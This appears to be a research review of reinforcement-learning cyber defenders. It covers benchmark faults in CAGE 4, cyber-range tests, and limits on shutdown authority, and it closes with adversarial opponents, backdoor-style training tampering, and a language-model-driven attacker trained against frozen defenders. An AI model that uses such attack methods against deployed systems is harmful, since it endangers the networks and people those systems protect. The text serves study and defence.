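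Restoring a machine takes it out of use whether or not an intruder was on it. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, give an example of a reward: −2 for a compromised machine, −1 for restoring one and +0.1 for not intervening. Suppose that an alert is correct with probability p, and that the intruder would otherwise hold the machine for k steps at 2 points a step. A restore costs 1 point and gives up the 0.1, so it is worthwhile only if

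2pk > 1.1

If one alert in four is correct, the intruder would have to stay for at least three steps for a restore to be worthwhile. If the designer had set the penalty for a restore at 5 points, the minimum would be 11 steps, so the policy would learn to tolerate intruders for longer.

False alarms are common in CAGE 4 because ordinary user activity can trigger alerts. In one set of runs, Rice and colleagues tracked which machines had unresolved alerts. On average, only 28.5% of these machines had an intruder, and only about half of the machines with an intruder had an unresolved alert.

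### The CAGE challenges

The Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation (CAGE) is a series of public competitions built on a simulator called CybORG. In CAGE 2, a single defender protects 13 machines in three subnets from an attacker trying to reach a critical server. At each step, the defender receives 52 bits of information and chooses among 145 actions. Many researchers now use MiniCAGE, a faster version with fewer bugs.

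CAGE 4 was the first in the series to combine a team of defenders with a company network and an attacker that works through several stages. Five agents each defend part of the network for 500 steps. The attacker chooses its actions using a table of probabilities. After gaining ordinary user access to a machine, for example, it usually either tries to take full control or looks for more machines, with equal probability. The team loses points when users lose work or cannot reach a service, and when the attacker completes an action that damages operations. A team that does nothing scores about −6,593, and the best of the 14 competition entries scored −113.81.

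Actions take time, unlike in CAGE 2. A restore takes five steps, removing a process takes three and analysing a machine takes two. These delays are more realistic, but they also led to the main fault the audit found.

### How KEEP and H-MARL Expert work

Later papers usually compare their defenders with KEEP or H-MARL Expert, because only these two have published code and trained weights. KEEP came fifth in the competition, and none of the four teams above it released code or weights.

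*Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (King, Bowman and Huang, 2025) describes the method behind KEEP. Earlier defenders received the network as a fixed list of machines, so a policy could learn, for example, that the seventh entry was always a database server. According to King and colleagues, reordering the list can make such policies no better than random.

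Their method represents the network as a graph, with machines as nodes and communication between them as edges. A graph neural network averages each machine's features with those of its neighbours and passes the result through a trained layer. After two rounds, each machine's features include information from machines up to two connections away. The same trained function then scores every action for every machine, and the policy converts the scores into probabilities. Adding a machine adds a row of scores, so the policy can run on the larger network without retraining. One version also adds a summary of the whole network to each machine's features, so the policy can compare actions on different machines. The researchers train the policy with PPO.

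King and colleagues report that in one simulator their defenders scored more than four times as high as earlier methods, and kept scoring well as the number of machines changed. In more complex simulators, the defenders also did better than earlier methods when the layout or the attacker changed. These results are evidence that a learned defender can handle new networks in a simulator, but they don't show how it would handle real alerts and software.

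H-MARL Expert divides the work among several policies, each trained for a different part of the task, and a master decides which one acts. Judging by the name, this master presumably follows fixed expert rules, whereas in H-MARL Meta it is also a trained policy. CAGE 4 shows an alert only in the step when it occurs, but H-MARL's software keeps it in memory until the defender restores the machine or removes the malicious process.

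### Ignored orders that still cost points

Rice and colleagues first confirmed both published scores. KEEP averaged −191.34, compared with a published −193.68, and H-MARL Expert averaged −131.34, compared with −129.53. The published scores are therefore reliable, but they depend on more than how well a policy defends the network.

While an agent is busy with one action, the simulator ignores any further order to it without queuing the order or reporting an error, and logs the agent as sleeping. The challenge's maintainers say this is intended, and the instructions tell agents to wait, but the documented observation does not show whether an agent is busy. The simulator also deducts one point for every restore order, including those it ignores, and the published reward tables do not include this penalty. The penalty is reasonable when a restore takes place, since the machine is out of use for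 a while, but an ignored order causes no such downtime.

KEEP and H-MARL Expert avoid the problem because their own software checks whether an agent is busy. The researchers switched these checks off and reran the same 100 episodes. The scores with the checks on differ slightly from the averages above because they come from a single run of those episodes.

| Defender | Score with check | Score without check | Restore orders to busy agents, per episode |
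|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −187.32 | −286.90 | 102.58 |
| H-MARL Expert | −136.43 | −282.41 | 145.98 |

H-MARL Expert lost more than twice as many points, even though the actions the simulator carried out were identical at every step of all 100 episodes.

The same fault distorted the researchers' early experiments on supervision. They wrote a supervisor program that could see every intrusion and order restores. When it sent orders immediately, 60.5% took effect with KEEP and 35.8% with H-MARL Expert. Against a more destructive attacker, this supervision recovered 49% of the additional loss for KEEP and 14% for H-MARL Expert, which suggested that H-MARL Expert was harder to direct. When the supervisor waited until agents were free, it recovered 67% and 59%, with overlapping margins of error. Researchers studying human oversight could make the same mistake and blame a defender for orders that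 the simulator discarded.

### How the charge can reverse a ranking

Suppose two invented defenders protect the same network. Defender A is better at limiting damage but often sends restore orders to busy agents.

| | Defender A | Defender B |
|---|---|---|
| Points lost to damage and disruption | 80 | 110 |
| Restores carried out | 40 | 30 |
| Restore orders ignored | 40 | 0 |
| Score as CAGE 4 calculates it | −160 | −140 |
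| Score if only completed restores cost a point | −120 | −140 |

B wins by 20 points under the existing rule, but the same events on the network would give A a 20-point win if ignored orders carried no penalty.

A similar difference appeared in the audit. In one test, a rule restored every machine that had an intruder and otherwise let KEEP act. The rule scored −520.29 when it sent orders without waiting for agents to be free, and −192.84 when it waited. KEEP alone scored −187.32, far better than the first version but too close to the second to distinguish them. Both versions executed the same actions, so ignored restore orders accounted for the entire 327-point difference between them.

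Even completed restores strongly affect the comparison between the two reference defenders. KEEP orders about 77 restores per episode, which account for 41.4% of its lost points. H-MARL Expert orders about 37, which account for 27.3% of its lost points. This difference explains 40.3 points of the 50.9-point gap between them, leaving about 11 points for everything else. Removing the charge for restores would not necessarily narrow the gap to 11 points, because both policies might behave differently if retrained without it.

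Many of KEEP's restores seem unnecessary. Only 45.6% were of machines that had an intruder just before the restore finished, though choosing machines at random would be expected to give 18.9%. If a restore counts as correct whenever the machine had an outstanding alert, the figure rises to 71.6%. A published accuracy figure for restores therefore means little without the definition of a correct restore.

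### How much of a score is chance

KEEP calculates a probability for each action and then draws one at random. The official evaluation script fixes the random seed for the simulated environment but not for the policy's draws, so running it twice gives different scores. To measure the effect, Rice and colleagues ran KEEP through the same 100 scenarios with four different seeds for the policy. Scores for the same scenario had a standard deviation of 59.39 points, while the underlying differences between scenarios had one of only 21.03. The share of the variance due to the policy's own draws is

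59.39² / (59.39² + 21.03²) = 88.9%

with a 95% interval of 71.6% to 99.8%. The average over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6.3 points. That is precise enough to separate KEEP from H-MARL Expert. But the top two competition entries were only 4.65 points apart, so if their scores vary as much as KEEP's, their order could be due to chance.

A policy that always gives the same output for the same input is easier to test, but removing the randomness from KEEP made it a much worse defender. Its score fell to −552.22 when it always took its most probable action.

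Retraining adds more variation in scores. The published training code starts every episode from the same network layout and uses only five of every 25 episodes it generates for learning. The researchers corrected the random seeds, gave each update a new layout, and trained KEEP from scratch three times. After 2,000 updates, the three policies scored −316.72, −218.71 and −189.97. Only the last matched the score of the published weights, so another team could follow the same procedure and get a considerably worse defender.

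### A more destructive scripted attacker

Both defenders did much worse against an attacker that Rice and colleagues call Wrecker. Once Wrecker has user access to a machine in a part of the network it has not yet searched, it tries to take full control 90% of the time, compared with 50% for the standard attacker. It also starts damaging operations sooner and strongly prefers to return to machines it already controls. KEEP's score fell from −187.32 to −1,115.65 and H-MARL Expert's from −136.43 to −842.76, each about six times the original loss.

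Most of the additional loss came from how Wrecker chose machines. With Wrecker's new action probabilities but the standard attacker's random choice of machine, KEEP scored −316.62. KEEP did better against some other scripted attackers than against the standard one, with a best average of −98.52. Its average varied by a factor of more than 11 depending on the attacker. The researchers wrote Wrecker by hand and did not search for the most damaging strategy, so an attacker that adapts to the defender could do more harm.

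### Similar problems in other research

The audit covers one benchmark and two learned defenders. CAGE 2 cannot have the same problem with busy agents because its actions finish in one step, and nobody has checked whether other simulators have it. In a broader review, McFadden and colleagues checked 66 papers for eleven methodological pitfalls and found an average of 5.8 per paper, with at least two in each. Of these papers, 71.2% did not fully show that training had settled on a stable policy, and 66.7% did not adequately examine how results varied between training runs.

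Only seven of the 66 papers are about autonomous network defence, and the review leaves out systems with several learning agents, such as the teams in CAGE 4. The percentages therefore describe DRL in cybersecurity generally and may not apply to CAGE 4 research.

McFadden and colleagues also tested defenders against two scripted attackers in MiniCAGE, where a perfect score is zero. B-line heads straight for the critical server, and Meander tries to take over the entire network on the way.

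| Attacker in training | Score against B-line | Score against Meander | Score against a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-line | −19.0 | −104.1 | −61.4 |
| Meander | −79.0 | −61.0 | −70.2 |
| Both | −40.2 | −79.2 | −60.2 |

The defender trained only against B-line lost more than five times as many points against Meander as against B-line. Training against both attackers reduced this weakness but doubled the loss against B-line. When tested against a mixture of the two, the defender trained on both did slightly better than the one trained on B-line alone, but the difference was well within the margin of error. Varied training is sensible, but in this experiment worse results against B-line mostly offset the improvement against Meander.

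The order of turns also affected the score. A defender trained to move before the attacker scored −17.2 in that order but −72.7 when the attacker moved first. The score of one trained to move second fell much less when the order was reversed, from −15.8 to −21.0. Real intruders do not take turns, so a policy that relies on moving first has learned something about the simulator that is useless on a real network.

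### Dense and sparse rewards

Most network-defence simulators use a dense reward, which combines many penalties and incentives at each step. The designer has to decide how many compromised laptops are as bad as one compromised server, and how much downtime to accept to prevent either. A sparse reward scores only a few clearly good or bad situations, so the designer avoids most of these comparisons.

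Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, compared the two approaches in MiniCAGE and on networks of 2 to 50 machines in Yawning Titan, a simpler simulator. They trained 25 policies for each combination of reward and settings. Reward scores are not comparable between policies trained on different rewards, so they counted compromised machines instead. They included machines that the attacker took and the defender restored within the same step, which the usual end-of-step record misses.

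The table gives the average number of compromised machines per step, so lower is better. The "worst outcome" in Yawning Titan is the loss of every machine, and in MiniCAGE it is an attack on the critical server.

| Reward | Yawning Titan | MiniCAGE | MiniCAGE, worst 5% of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse: +1 while the network is safe | 2.69 | 1.29 | 3.11 |
| Sparse: +1 while safe, −1 for the worst outcome | 2.00 | 1.35 | 2.93 |
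| Sparse: only −1 for the worst outcome | 10.29 | 2.77 | 3.64 |
| Dense, with penalties for actions | 6.21 | 1.41 | 2.02 |

The two sparse rewards that give the defender points for a safe network did best on average in both simulators. They work partly because each episode starts with an uncompromised network, so the defender earns points at once and learns to keep earning them. A reward that only penalises the worst outcome gives less guidance as the defender improves and that outcome becomes rarer. In MiniCAGE, the policies rewarded for a safe network also used fewer restores than those trained on the standard dense reward, even though their rewards did not penalise restores. An explicit penalty like the one in CAGE 4 may therefore be unnecessary to prevent wasteful restores.

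The advantage of sparse rewards was large in Yawning Titan but small in MiniCAGE, where the dense reward did better in the worst 5% of results. Counting machines also treats a laptop and the critical server as equally important. With the first sparse reward, the attacker gained full control of far fewer machines outside the user subnet, but it attacked the critical server 0.28 times per episode, compared with 0.03 under the dense reward. This is about a ninefold increase, though Bates and colleagues call it slight. An operator who cares most about that server has good reason to choose the dense reward.

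### Proposals for better environments

Hicks and colleagues based their recommendations on a 2025 workshop with 25 specialists from universities, companies and government. They want observations to come from realistic monitoring tools, without "magic" information such as a list of every compromised machine. They also recommend varied attackers, realistic user activity, actions with different durations, and preventing policies from choosing impossible actions. They want evaluators to report which machines the attacker reached and how, as well as the average reward. They also favour sparse rewards, but this doesn't independently support the findings of Bates and colleagues, because two of that study's three authors, Bates and Hicks, also co-wrote this paper.

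CAGE 4 already gives actions different durations, but its handling of busy agents shows that a more realistic simulator also needs to give the policy more information. Rice and colleagues propose that the simulator should reject orders to busy agents with an error, include in the observation which agents are busy, and penalise only the restores it accepts. They also propose that the evaluation script should fix the policy's random seed and record the reward and the true state of the network at each step.

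Correcting the simulator would make new scores hard to compare with old ones. The maintainers gave this reason in 2024 when they said they would probably leave another inconsistency in the restore penalty unchanged. They could publish a corrected version alongside the original, but outsiders could rescore only one of the five best competition entries, KEEP, because the four teams ranked above it released neither code nor weights.

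## Learned network defenders outside the simulator

Fixing the faults in CAGE 4 would make its scores more informative, but a defender also has to work with real software, where commands fail and ordinary office work sets off alerts. A few research teams have tested learned defenders on networks of virtual machines, and British contractors have installed some on military test equipment. Rice and colleagues know of none in production, but they are three researchers who did not survey companies, so one may be in private use.

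Companies rely on fixed playbooks instead of defenders trained by reinforcement learning, and language models may offer a third option. Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* (2025), from the engineering consultancy that led much of Britain's research on the subject, reports that off-the-shelf language models showed promise as defenders without special training, but responded slowly and had limited memory. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, plans to have a national defence system that uses autonomous software agents running within five years, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*. Such agents may not need a simulator for training, but their owners still need a realistic network to test them on.

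### A two-hour attack on 37 machines

The most demanding published test of learned defenders is reported in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, September 2026). The team, mostly from KTH Royal Institute of Technology, used Crate, a cyber range run by the Swedish Defence Research Agency. The test network had 37 virtual machines and was designed for tracking maintenance, buying spare parts and storing payroll data. Simulated employees exchanged emails, opened files and visited internal websites, and a simulated administrator occasionally logged in to other machines.

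An automated attack tool called Lore attacked the network for two hours, about as long as it needed to reach its goals when nobody stopped it. In its "Guided" setting, Lore took the fastest route to the payroll server. In its "Exploratory" setting, it chose machines more randomly and had more actions available. It always started from a log server that the researchers had accidentally left without monitoring software. No defender could see or disconnect that server, so none could drive Lore out completely.

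Every 30 seconds, an automated defender checked for new alerts and could either power off one machine or block its traffic with other parts of the network. It could not undo either action. The researchers tested two learned policies, which they had trained with PPO on two million simulated steps with varied attackers, entry points and network layouts. One policy trained on accurate alerts and the other on noisy ones, with a 1% chance of a false or missing alert for each possible attack step. A third defender followed a hand-written rule and acted on every machine with an alert, and a fourth did nothing. Five people with experience of log analysis also did the task, using a monitoring dashboard and the same two commands.

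### What the defenders' decisions cost

The cost of each 30-second step was

r(t) = Σ (C + I) over machines the attacker controls + Σ A over machines the defender has shut down

where C, I and A rate the importance of each machine's confidentiality, integrity and availability from 1 to 5. Blocking a machine's traffic cost half of A. The outside party that designed the network's functions chose the ratings, and the researchers added up the costs over the whole attack.

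An office computer had C = 2, I = 5 and A = 5, so the defender lost 7 points per step when the attacker controlled it, 5 when it was powered off and 2.5 when it was blocked. Suppose an alert means, with probability p, that the attacker is about to take over the computer and keep it until the end. Powering the computer off is worthwhile only if 7p > 5, so the alert has to be right at least 71% of the time. If blocking the computer would also stop the takeover, 36% is enough to justify a block. An attacker who uses one computer to reach others does more damage than this, which would justify acting on weaker evidence.

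The table gives the average total cost, so lower is better.

| Defender | Guided, no users | Guided, with users | Exploratory, no users | Exploratory, with users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,904 | 2,883 | 11,020 | 10,875 |
| Hand-written rule | 4,721 | 9,525 | 11,586 | 12,157 |
| Learned, accurate alerts in training | 6,307 | 13,205 | 12,422 | 14,270 |
| Learned, noisy alerts in training | 3,214 | 5,812 | 7,779 | 8,597 |
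| People | not tested | 2,956 | not tested | 2,875 |

In Nyberg and colleagues' tests, the learned policy trained on noisy alerts beat the rule in all four conditions, but the one trained on accurate alerts lost in all four. Exposure to false alarms in training mattered more than whether a defender was learned. The paper's statement that the learned policies did better overall than the rule is therefore true of only one of them.

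Against the Guided Lore attacker, every automated defender did worse than no defender. The attacker took over few valuable machines, so shutting down the wrong ones easily did more harm than the attack. The researchers estimate that the attack's damage would have to count roughly 30% more before any of their automated defenders was worth using. That fits the averages without users, but the averages with users imply that the damage would have to count about 3.4 times as much.

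Against the Exploratory attacker, the policy trained on noisy alerts had a lower average cost than having no defender, but its results varied widely. There were about 30 runs per defender, or seven or eight per condition if evenly spread. If so, the policy's advantage of 2,278 points with users present is only 1.3 standard errors. It had a similar advantage without users, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

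### How people handled false alarms

The five people lost between 2,372 and 3,497 points in total. The two who faced the Exploratory attacker lost an average of 1,806 points to the attack and 1,069 to their own shutdowns and blocks. Against the same attacker, the policy trained on accurate alerts lost 1,815 points to the attack and 12,456 to its own actions. The people therefore protected the network about as well with about a twelfth of the disruption. The sample is small, but this gap is far larger than the differences between the five people.

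False alarms explain much of the automated defenders' trouble. With neither an attacker nor a defender on the network, false alerts for each possible attack step appeared in 1.7% of time steps without users and 3.3% with them. The higher rate amounts to about eight false alerts per attack step in a two-hour run. Even the policy trained on noisy alerts had practised with less than a third of that rate. Against the Guided attacker, adding users raised that policy's cost by 81% and doubled the rule's. Against the Exploratory attacker, whose scans set off alerts on the office computers anyway, adding users raised the active automated defenders' costs by only 5% to 15%. The attack itself also did more damage to networks defended by the rule or the other learned policy, possibly because a defender that can act only once every 30 seconds wastes turns on false alarms.

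The monitoring software reports thousands of kinds of event, so someone has to decide which ones indicate which attack step. The researchers did this after watching a week of activity that included Lore's own attacks, which gave the automated defenders an advantage they might not have elsewhere. Another attacker could set off alerts that nobody had linked to an attack step, and the policies would never receive those alerts.

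### Why machines can come and go

Office networks change constantly as people add laptops and retire servers. The Swedish policies can follow such changes without retraining because their input is a database of facts, such as "this application is connected to that network" or "someone has tried to log in here".

A program turns these facts into a graph that links each machine, user account or network connection to the facts about it. A graph neural network then scores the possible actions, much as in KEEP, one of the reference defenders in CAGE 4. The policy receives machine types but not names, so it cannot learn that a server called "payroll" is always the target. It can distinguish two office computers only by their connections and alerts.

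The design also helps during an attack. When a defender powers off a machine, the program deletes it from the database, and the policy keeps working with the machines that remain.

Before each run, the researchers removed randomly chosen machines from a list of three, and they found no significant effect on any defender's score. The test was mild, because at most three of the 37 machines were removed and none was on the Guided attacker's route. It shows that the policies run on slightly different networks without retraining, but not that they would defend a network of 500 machines well.

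### Smaller testbeds, and training without a simulator

Earlier teams had also worked outside the simulator, but Nyberg and colleagues found none that had used ten or more machines. Iturbe and colleagues trained defenders directly on four virtual machines and a digital measurement system, with 13 types of action and no users apart from the attacker. Hughes and colleagues also used four machines, and Le and colleagues used five. All of these defenders were built for a fixed network. Tests without simulated employees also provide little evidence about the false alarms that ordinary work causes. In the Swedish experiment, such false alarms raised the average cost of every active automated defender.

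Training on real software avoids the gap between simulation and real systems, which can be large. Policies trained in CybORG, the simulator behind the CAGE challenges, succeeded only 66% of the time when its developers moved them to a matching network of virtual machines. *FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) cites this result as a reason to train in the network itself. Its "operational network" is an emulated one, with eight virtual machines running real services with real vulnerabilities, scripted attackers and simulated users.

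Experience accumulates slowly on real software, so the method has to learn more from each attack. After each batch of attacks, the program trains a world model to predict what the defender will observe next and what reward it will get. The policy then trains mostly inside that model. The model has separate parts for the effects of the defender's actions and for user activity. If the defender isolates a machine just as somebody logs in, a model without this separation may attribute the resulting alerts to the wrong cause. A third network predicts the attacker's next move.

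Training took three days on eight copies of the network. Each attack lasted 500 seconds, so training covered at most about 4,150 attacks and 415,000 decisions, roughly a fifth of the steps used to train each Swedish policy. The table shows the average loss after training. The "Avoidant" attacker withdraws from a machine if it suspects a decoy, while the "Enticed" attacker carries on if the target looks valuable.

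| Defender | Loss, Avoidant attacker | Loss, Enticed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| FOE-Dreamer | 48 | 38 |
| World model without the two additions | 78 | 58 |
| Rainbow, learning without a world model | 102 | 76 |
| Hand-written rules | 138 | 88 |
| None | 178 | 285 |

FOE-Dreamer's loss was about half of Rainbow's, and a plain world model accounts for slightly less than half of that improvement. The rest depends partly on the attacker predictor, which learned from a complete record of the attacker's actions. The testbed can supply this record for training, but a real intruder does not leave one. Rainbow did not receive the record, so the comparison favours FOE-Dreamer. Du and Kiekintveld tested the defenders only against the two attackers used in training, and report that FOE-Dreamer sometimes isolated and restored a machine repeatedly while the attacker's identity was uncertain.

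A company with only one copy of its network would need 24 days of continuous attacks to collect the same experience, and would have to restore every machine after each attack. The method is therefore better suited to training on a faithful copy than on a network in use.

### Britain's programme and its tests

The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the research arm of Britain's Ministry of Defence, funded the largest of the efforts described here. *Automatic Jack* (2021), a Dstl contract document, explains that the work was needed because military networks were becoming more complex and attacks more sophisticated, which required defenders to choose and carry out responses quickly. The four-year programme, Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD), aimed to develop "self-defending, self-recovering concepts" for military equipment, according to Dstl's *Python Developers to Support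 the Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD) Project* (2021). The programme also contributed to the development of CAGE.

QinetiQ's *Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence* reports that Frazer-Nash's side supplied the defenders and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, tested them. The programme had spent more than £20 million on over 100 research tasks by the time it ended in March 2025.

Two of the projects reached physical equipment. In one, contractors installed a team of policies trained by reinforcement learning on Dstl's stand-in for the system that manages a Royal Navy ship's machinery. Dstl wrote a layer of software between the policies and the equipment to reduce the simulator gap. Frazer-Nash believes the installation was a world first for military industrial controls. In the other, a "cyber first aid" system ran on a Dstl drone and could contain an attack itself or recommend a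 step to an operator with no cyber training. Initial field trials showed that the system could be connected to the drone and respond. This doesn't show how often it chooses the right response.

QinetiQ's *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps* explains how the testers evaluated a defender that other companies had trained. They first tested candidates in a simulator called PrimAITE and then moved the best one to PalisAIDE, a cyber range. Instead of counting compromised machines, they measured how far the network's users could still achieve four mission objectives. Four kinds of run separate the effect of the attack from the effect of the defender:

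| Attack | Defender | What the run measures |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Normal mission success |
| Yes | No | Damage from the attack |
| Yes | Yes | How much the defender recovers |
| No | Yes | Harm from the defender itself |

The last kind is easy to overlook because researchers usually test defenders only under attack. In an example with invented numbers, a defender raises mission success from 40% to 80% during attacks but lowers it from 95% to 88% the rest of the time. Running it continuously is then worthwhile only if attacks take up more than about 15% of the time. An owner who is rarely attacked would do better to switch it on only when there is other evidence of an intrusion.

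QinetiQ traced differences between the two test environments to how the teams had configured them, and concluded that more varied training could make the defenders more robust. It says the armed forces still need a framework for deciding when a defender is good enough to accept.

The follow-on contract is narrower. Frazer-Nash's *New contract award to extend UK Defence Cyber research* (2025) describes two years of work on situational awareness, which means helping human or future AI users understand what is happening on a network. That work is easier to justify than automatic shutdowns, because a mistaken picture of the network does no harm until somebody acts on it.

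### Authority to shut machines down

Rule-based playbooks already disconnect machines without human approval, and owners can accept this because each rule states when it applies. Nobody can read when a learned policy will act, and Nyberg and colleagues found that a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, did not fully represent one of their policies. Owners therefore have to limit what a learned policy can do.

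The first limit is a list of permitted actions for each machine. Frazer-Nash reports that the drone project was to be the first in the British programme to use such "rules of engagement". A briefing paper from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had recommended them. The program that carries out the commands should enforce the list, because a policy that has learned to avoid an action may still choose it in an unfamiliar situation. The list should also cap the number of machines that can be down at once. At one action every 30 seconds, a faulty policy could power off all 16 office computers in the Swedish network within eight minutes.

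Permitted actions need testing for side effects too. The Swedish team's first version of the blocking command also cut off the machine's monitoring software, so the defender could no longer see what happened there. The team also dropped the command to delete a user account, because Lore usually took over the main administrator account, and deleting that account stopped the machine from working.

A learned defender should have more freedom to take reversible actions than irreversible ones. An owner can lift a traffic block quickly, while a reboot ends people's sessions and restoring a machine from a clean copy can destroy recent work. A block could also be set to expire. In the Swedish cost measure, a mistaken block on an office computer adds 600 points over two hours but only 75 if it expires after 15 minutes. A correct block would expire too, so a person has to review it before then.

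Human approval makes most sense for shutting down important servers, because people handled false alarms much better. Approval takes time, but Lore needed about two hours to reach its goals, so a delay of a few minutes would often have been acceptable. The number of requests is a harder problem. The policy trained on noisy alerts chose to wait 94% of the time. If that applies to all 240 steps, it would have needed approval about 14 times in two hours. On a network that produced 100 times as many requests, somebody would have to answer one every five seconds, and would probably start approving them without looking. A large organisation would have to let the policy take minor actions alone and require approval only for the few that could stop the organisation's work.

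The owner also needs a log of what the policy observed, what it ordered, who approved the order and what happened, because the outcome can differ from the order. In the Swedish experiment, some commands never ran because a queue was full, but the software treated them all as successful. Simulated employees also switched machines back on after a defender had powered them off, until the researchers removed that ability. A log that records only orders would still show these machines as off.

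Before granting the policy any authority, the owner can let it make recommendations that nobody carries out and have analysts judge each one. By the rule of three, about 300 recommended shutdowns without a mistake would show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% are wrong, provided that the recommendations are independent and the network stays similar. Such a trial is a good test of false alarms, which are common, but it reveals little about missed attacks because few real intrusions are likely to occur during it. To learn about missed attacks, the owner has to stage attacks and compare every episode with one that has no defender. For several rounds, a fault in Lore left the Swedish network under almost no attack, and the researchers credited their defenders with stopping the attacks until they noticed that doing nothing worked just as well.

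## Attacks on the learned policy itself

The attack tool in the Swedish experiment took no account of how the defender made its decisions. A determined intruder could study the defender as well as the network, and look for situations in which the defender decides badly, which may include some its developers have never seen. Someone who wanted to make a driverless car stop or swerve could study its driving policy in the same way.

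Attackers can target a policy in three ways. They can falsify its observations, such as sensor readings or camera images, which can lead it to choose actions that don't suit the real situation. They can tamper with its training to plant behaviour that stays hidden until they trigger it. They can also act as its opponent and choose moves it handles badly, without altering the policy or its sensors. This third attack usually needs the least access, because other drivers and intruders are already part of the policy's environment.

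### Opponents that win by playing badly

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, studied simulated humanoid robots that compete in simple games. In one game a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Both had learned by self-play. The researchers froze the runner's policy and trained a new blocker against it with PPO. Freezing the runner turns the two-player game into an ordinary Markov decision process for the attacker:

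T_attacker(s, a) = T(s, a, b), where b is the action that the frozen policy chooses in state s

The runner's responses become part of the environment, so the methods that train a policy can also train its attacker.

The new blocker won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for a normal one, after less than 3% as much training as the runner. It never stood up, but lay on the ground in contorted positions that led the runner's policy to choose poor actions. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of its games against the new blocker but lost 78% against the normal one. The attack therefore worked through what the runner observed. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of their games, so unfamiliarity alone does not explain the result.

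Retraining the runner protected it from this blocker, but repeating the attack produced another blocker that beat the retrained runner. Gleave and colleagues also point out that developers of safety-critical systems normally freeze a policy after validating it. Freezing makes the policy easier to test but also gives the attacker a fixed target.

The robots were clumsy, so their vulnerability might have come from a lack of skill. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this by attacking KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a network trained by self-play with a search through possible continuations. The researchers could run the network on any position but could not see its weights. Their attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and training it took less than 14% of the computation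 used to train KataGo.

An attacker trained to beat the Go program KataGo loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to leave a large ring-shaped group of stones open to capture, a mistake that novices can easily learn to avoid. Deeper search helped KataGo only partly, and the attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Human experts learned the strategy and used it to beat several other superhuman programs.

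### Defences that stop only the known attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began adding positions from the attack to the program's training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and two defences of their own. For the first defence, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and retraining the program to resist it. For the second, they replaced KataGo's usual type of network with a transformer. They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

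| Defence | Positions searched per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on known attacks, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Training on known attacks, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

Retraining worked against the attacks it covered. KataGo's retrained versions defended well against the original attacker, and the program from the ninth round beat all the attackers from earlier rounds. Retraining also made new attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games at 512 positions won only 4% at 4,096. But that attacker had needed less than 5% of the computing used for the defended program. During the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them.

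Since the transformer was vulnerable too, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against copies of itself may never explore the strategies that would expose its mistakes. The driving policies from Gigaflow and Tartu also learned through self-play, although Gigaflow's random reward weights give each driver more varied neighbours.

Unlike Go players, road users have to cooperate, and Gleave and colleagues note that in such settings even the best policy may be exploitable. For example, if a car always brakes for pedestrians, anyone can hold it up by stepping in front of it. A fair test of a driving policy is whether an opponent can cause a crash that a careful driver would have avoided.

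### An adaptive attacker in CAGE 4

Network defence is closer to Go, because the intruder is an actual opponent. In *Trident*, Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026) trained a separate attacker against each of four defenders in the CAGE 4 benchmark. A small language model reads a summary of an earlier attack and proposes a strategy. A second model turns the strategy into a program that changes how CAGE 4's standard attacker chooses its targets and actions. The simulator runs the program against the frozen defender, and the first model learns from the result.

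| Defender | Score, standard attacker | Score, trained attacker | Extra points lost | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph-based, using KEEP's method | −202 | −2,084 | 1,881 | 930% |
| HMARL3 | −133 | −850 | 717 | 541% |
| HMARL4 | −941 | −2,242 | 1,301 | 138% |
| MARL | −171 | −1,717 | 1,546 | 903% |

The main result is an average degradation of 628%. The figure can exceed 100% because the scores are negative and count losses. It means the defenders' losses were on average about 7.3 times as large as before.

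The percentage increase in losses depends heavily on each defender's starting score. HMARL4 lost almost twice as many extra points as HMARL3, but its percentage increase is only a quarter as large because it was already doing badly. Adding up the four scores before comparing them gives an increase of 376% instead of 628%.

The percentage change in a score also depends on where zero is set. If CAGE 4 gave every team an extra point for each of the 500 steps, nothing on the network would change, but HMARL3's drop would be from 367 to −350, or 195%, and HMARL4's from −441 to −1,742, or 295%. HMARL4 would now look more fragile than HMARL3.

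A better comparison is with the loss under the same attack and no defender, which would show how much damage each defender still prevented. A team that does nothing loses about 6,593 points to the standard attacker, so the defenders may still have been useful. The scoring also deducts a point for every restore order, so part of the extra loss may come from the defenders' own responses.

A hand-written attacker was enough to expose much of the weakness. Rice and colleagues tested theirs, Wrecker, against H-MARL Expert, whose starting score is very close to HMARL3's. Wrecker had already reduced that score to −843, almost the same as HMARL3's −850 against the trained attacker. The trained attacker did considerably more damage to the graph-based defender than Wrecker had done to KEEP, though Masukawa's team had retrained the graph-based defender. In one published example, the trained attacker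 gives priority to machines it already controls, as Wrecker does.

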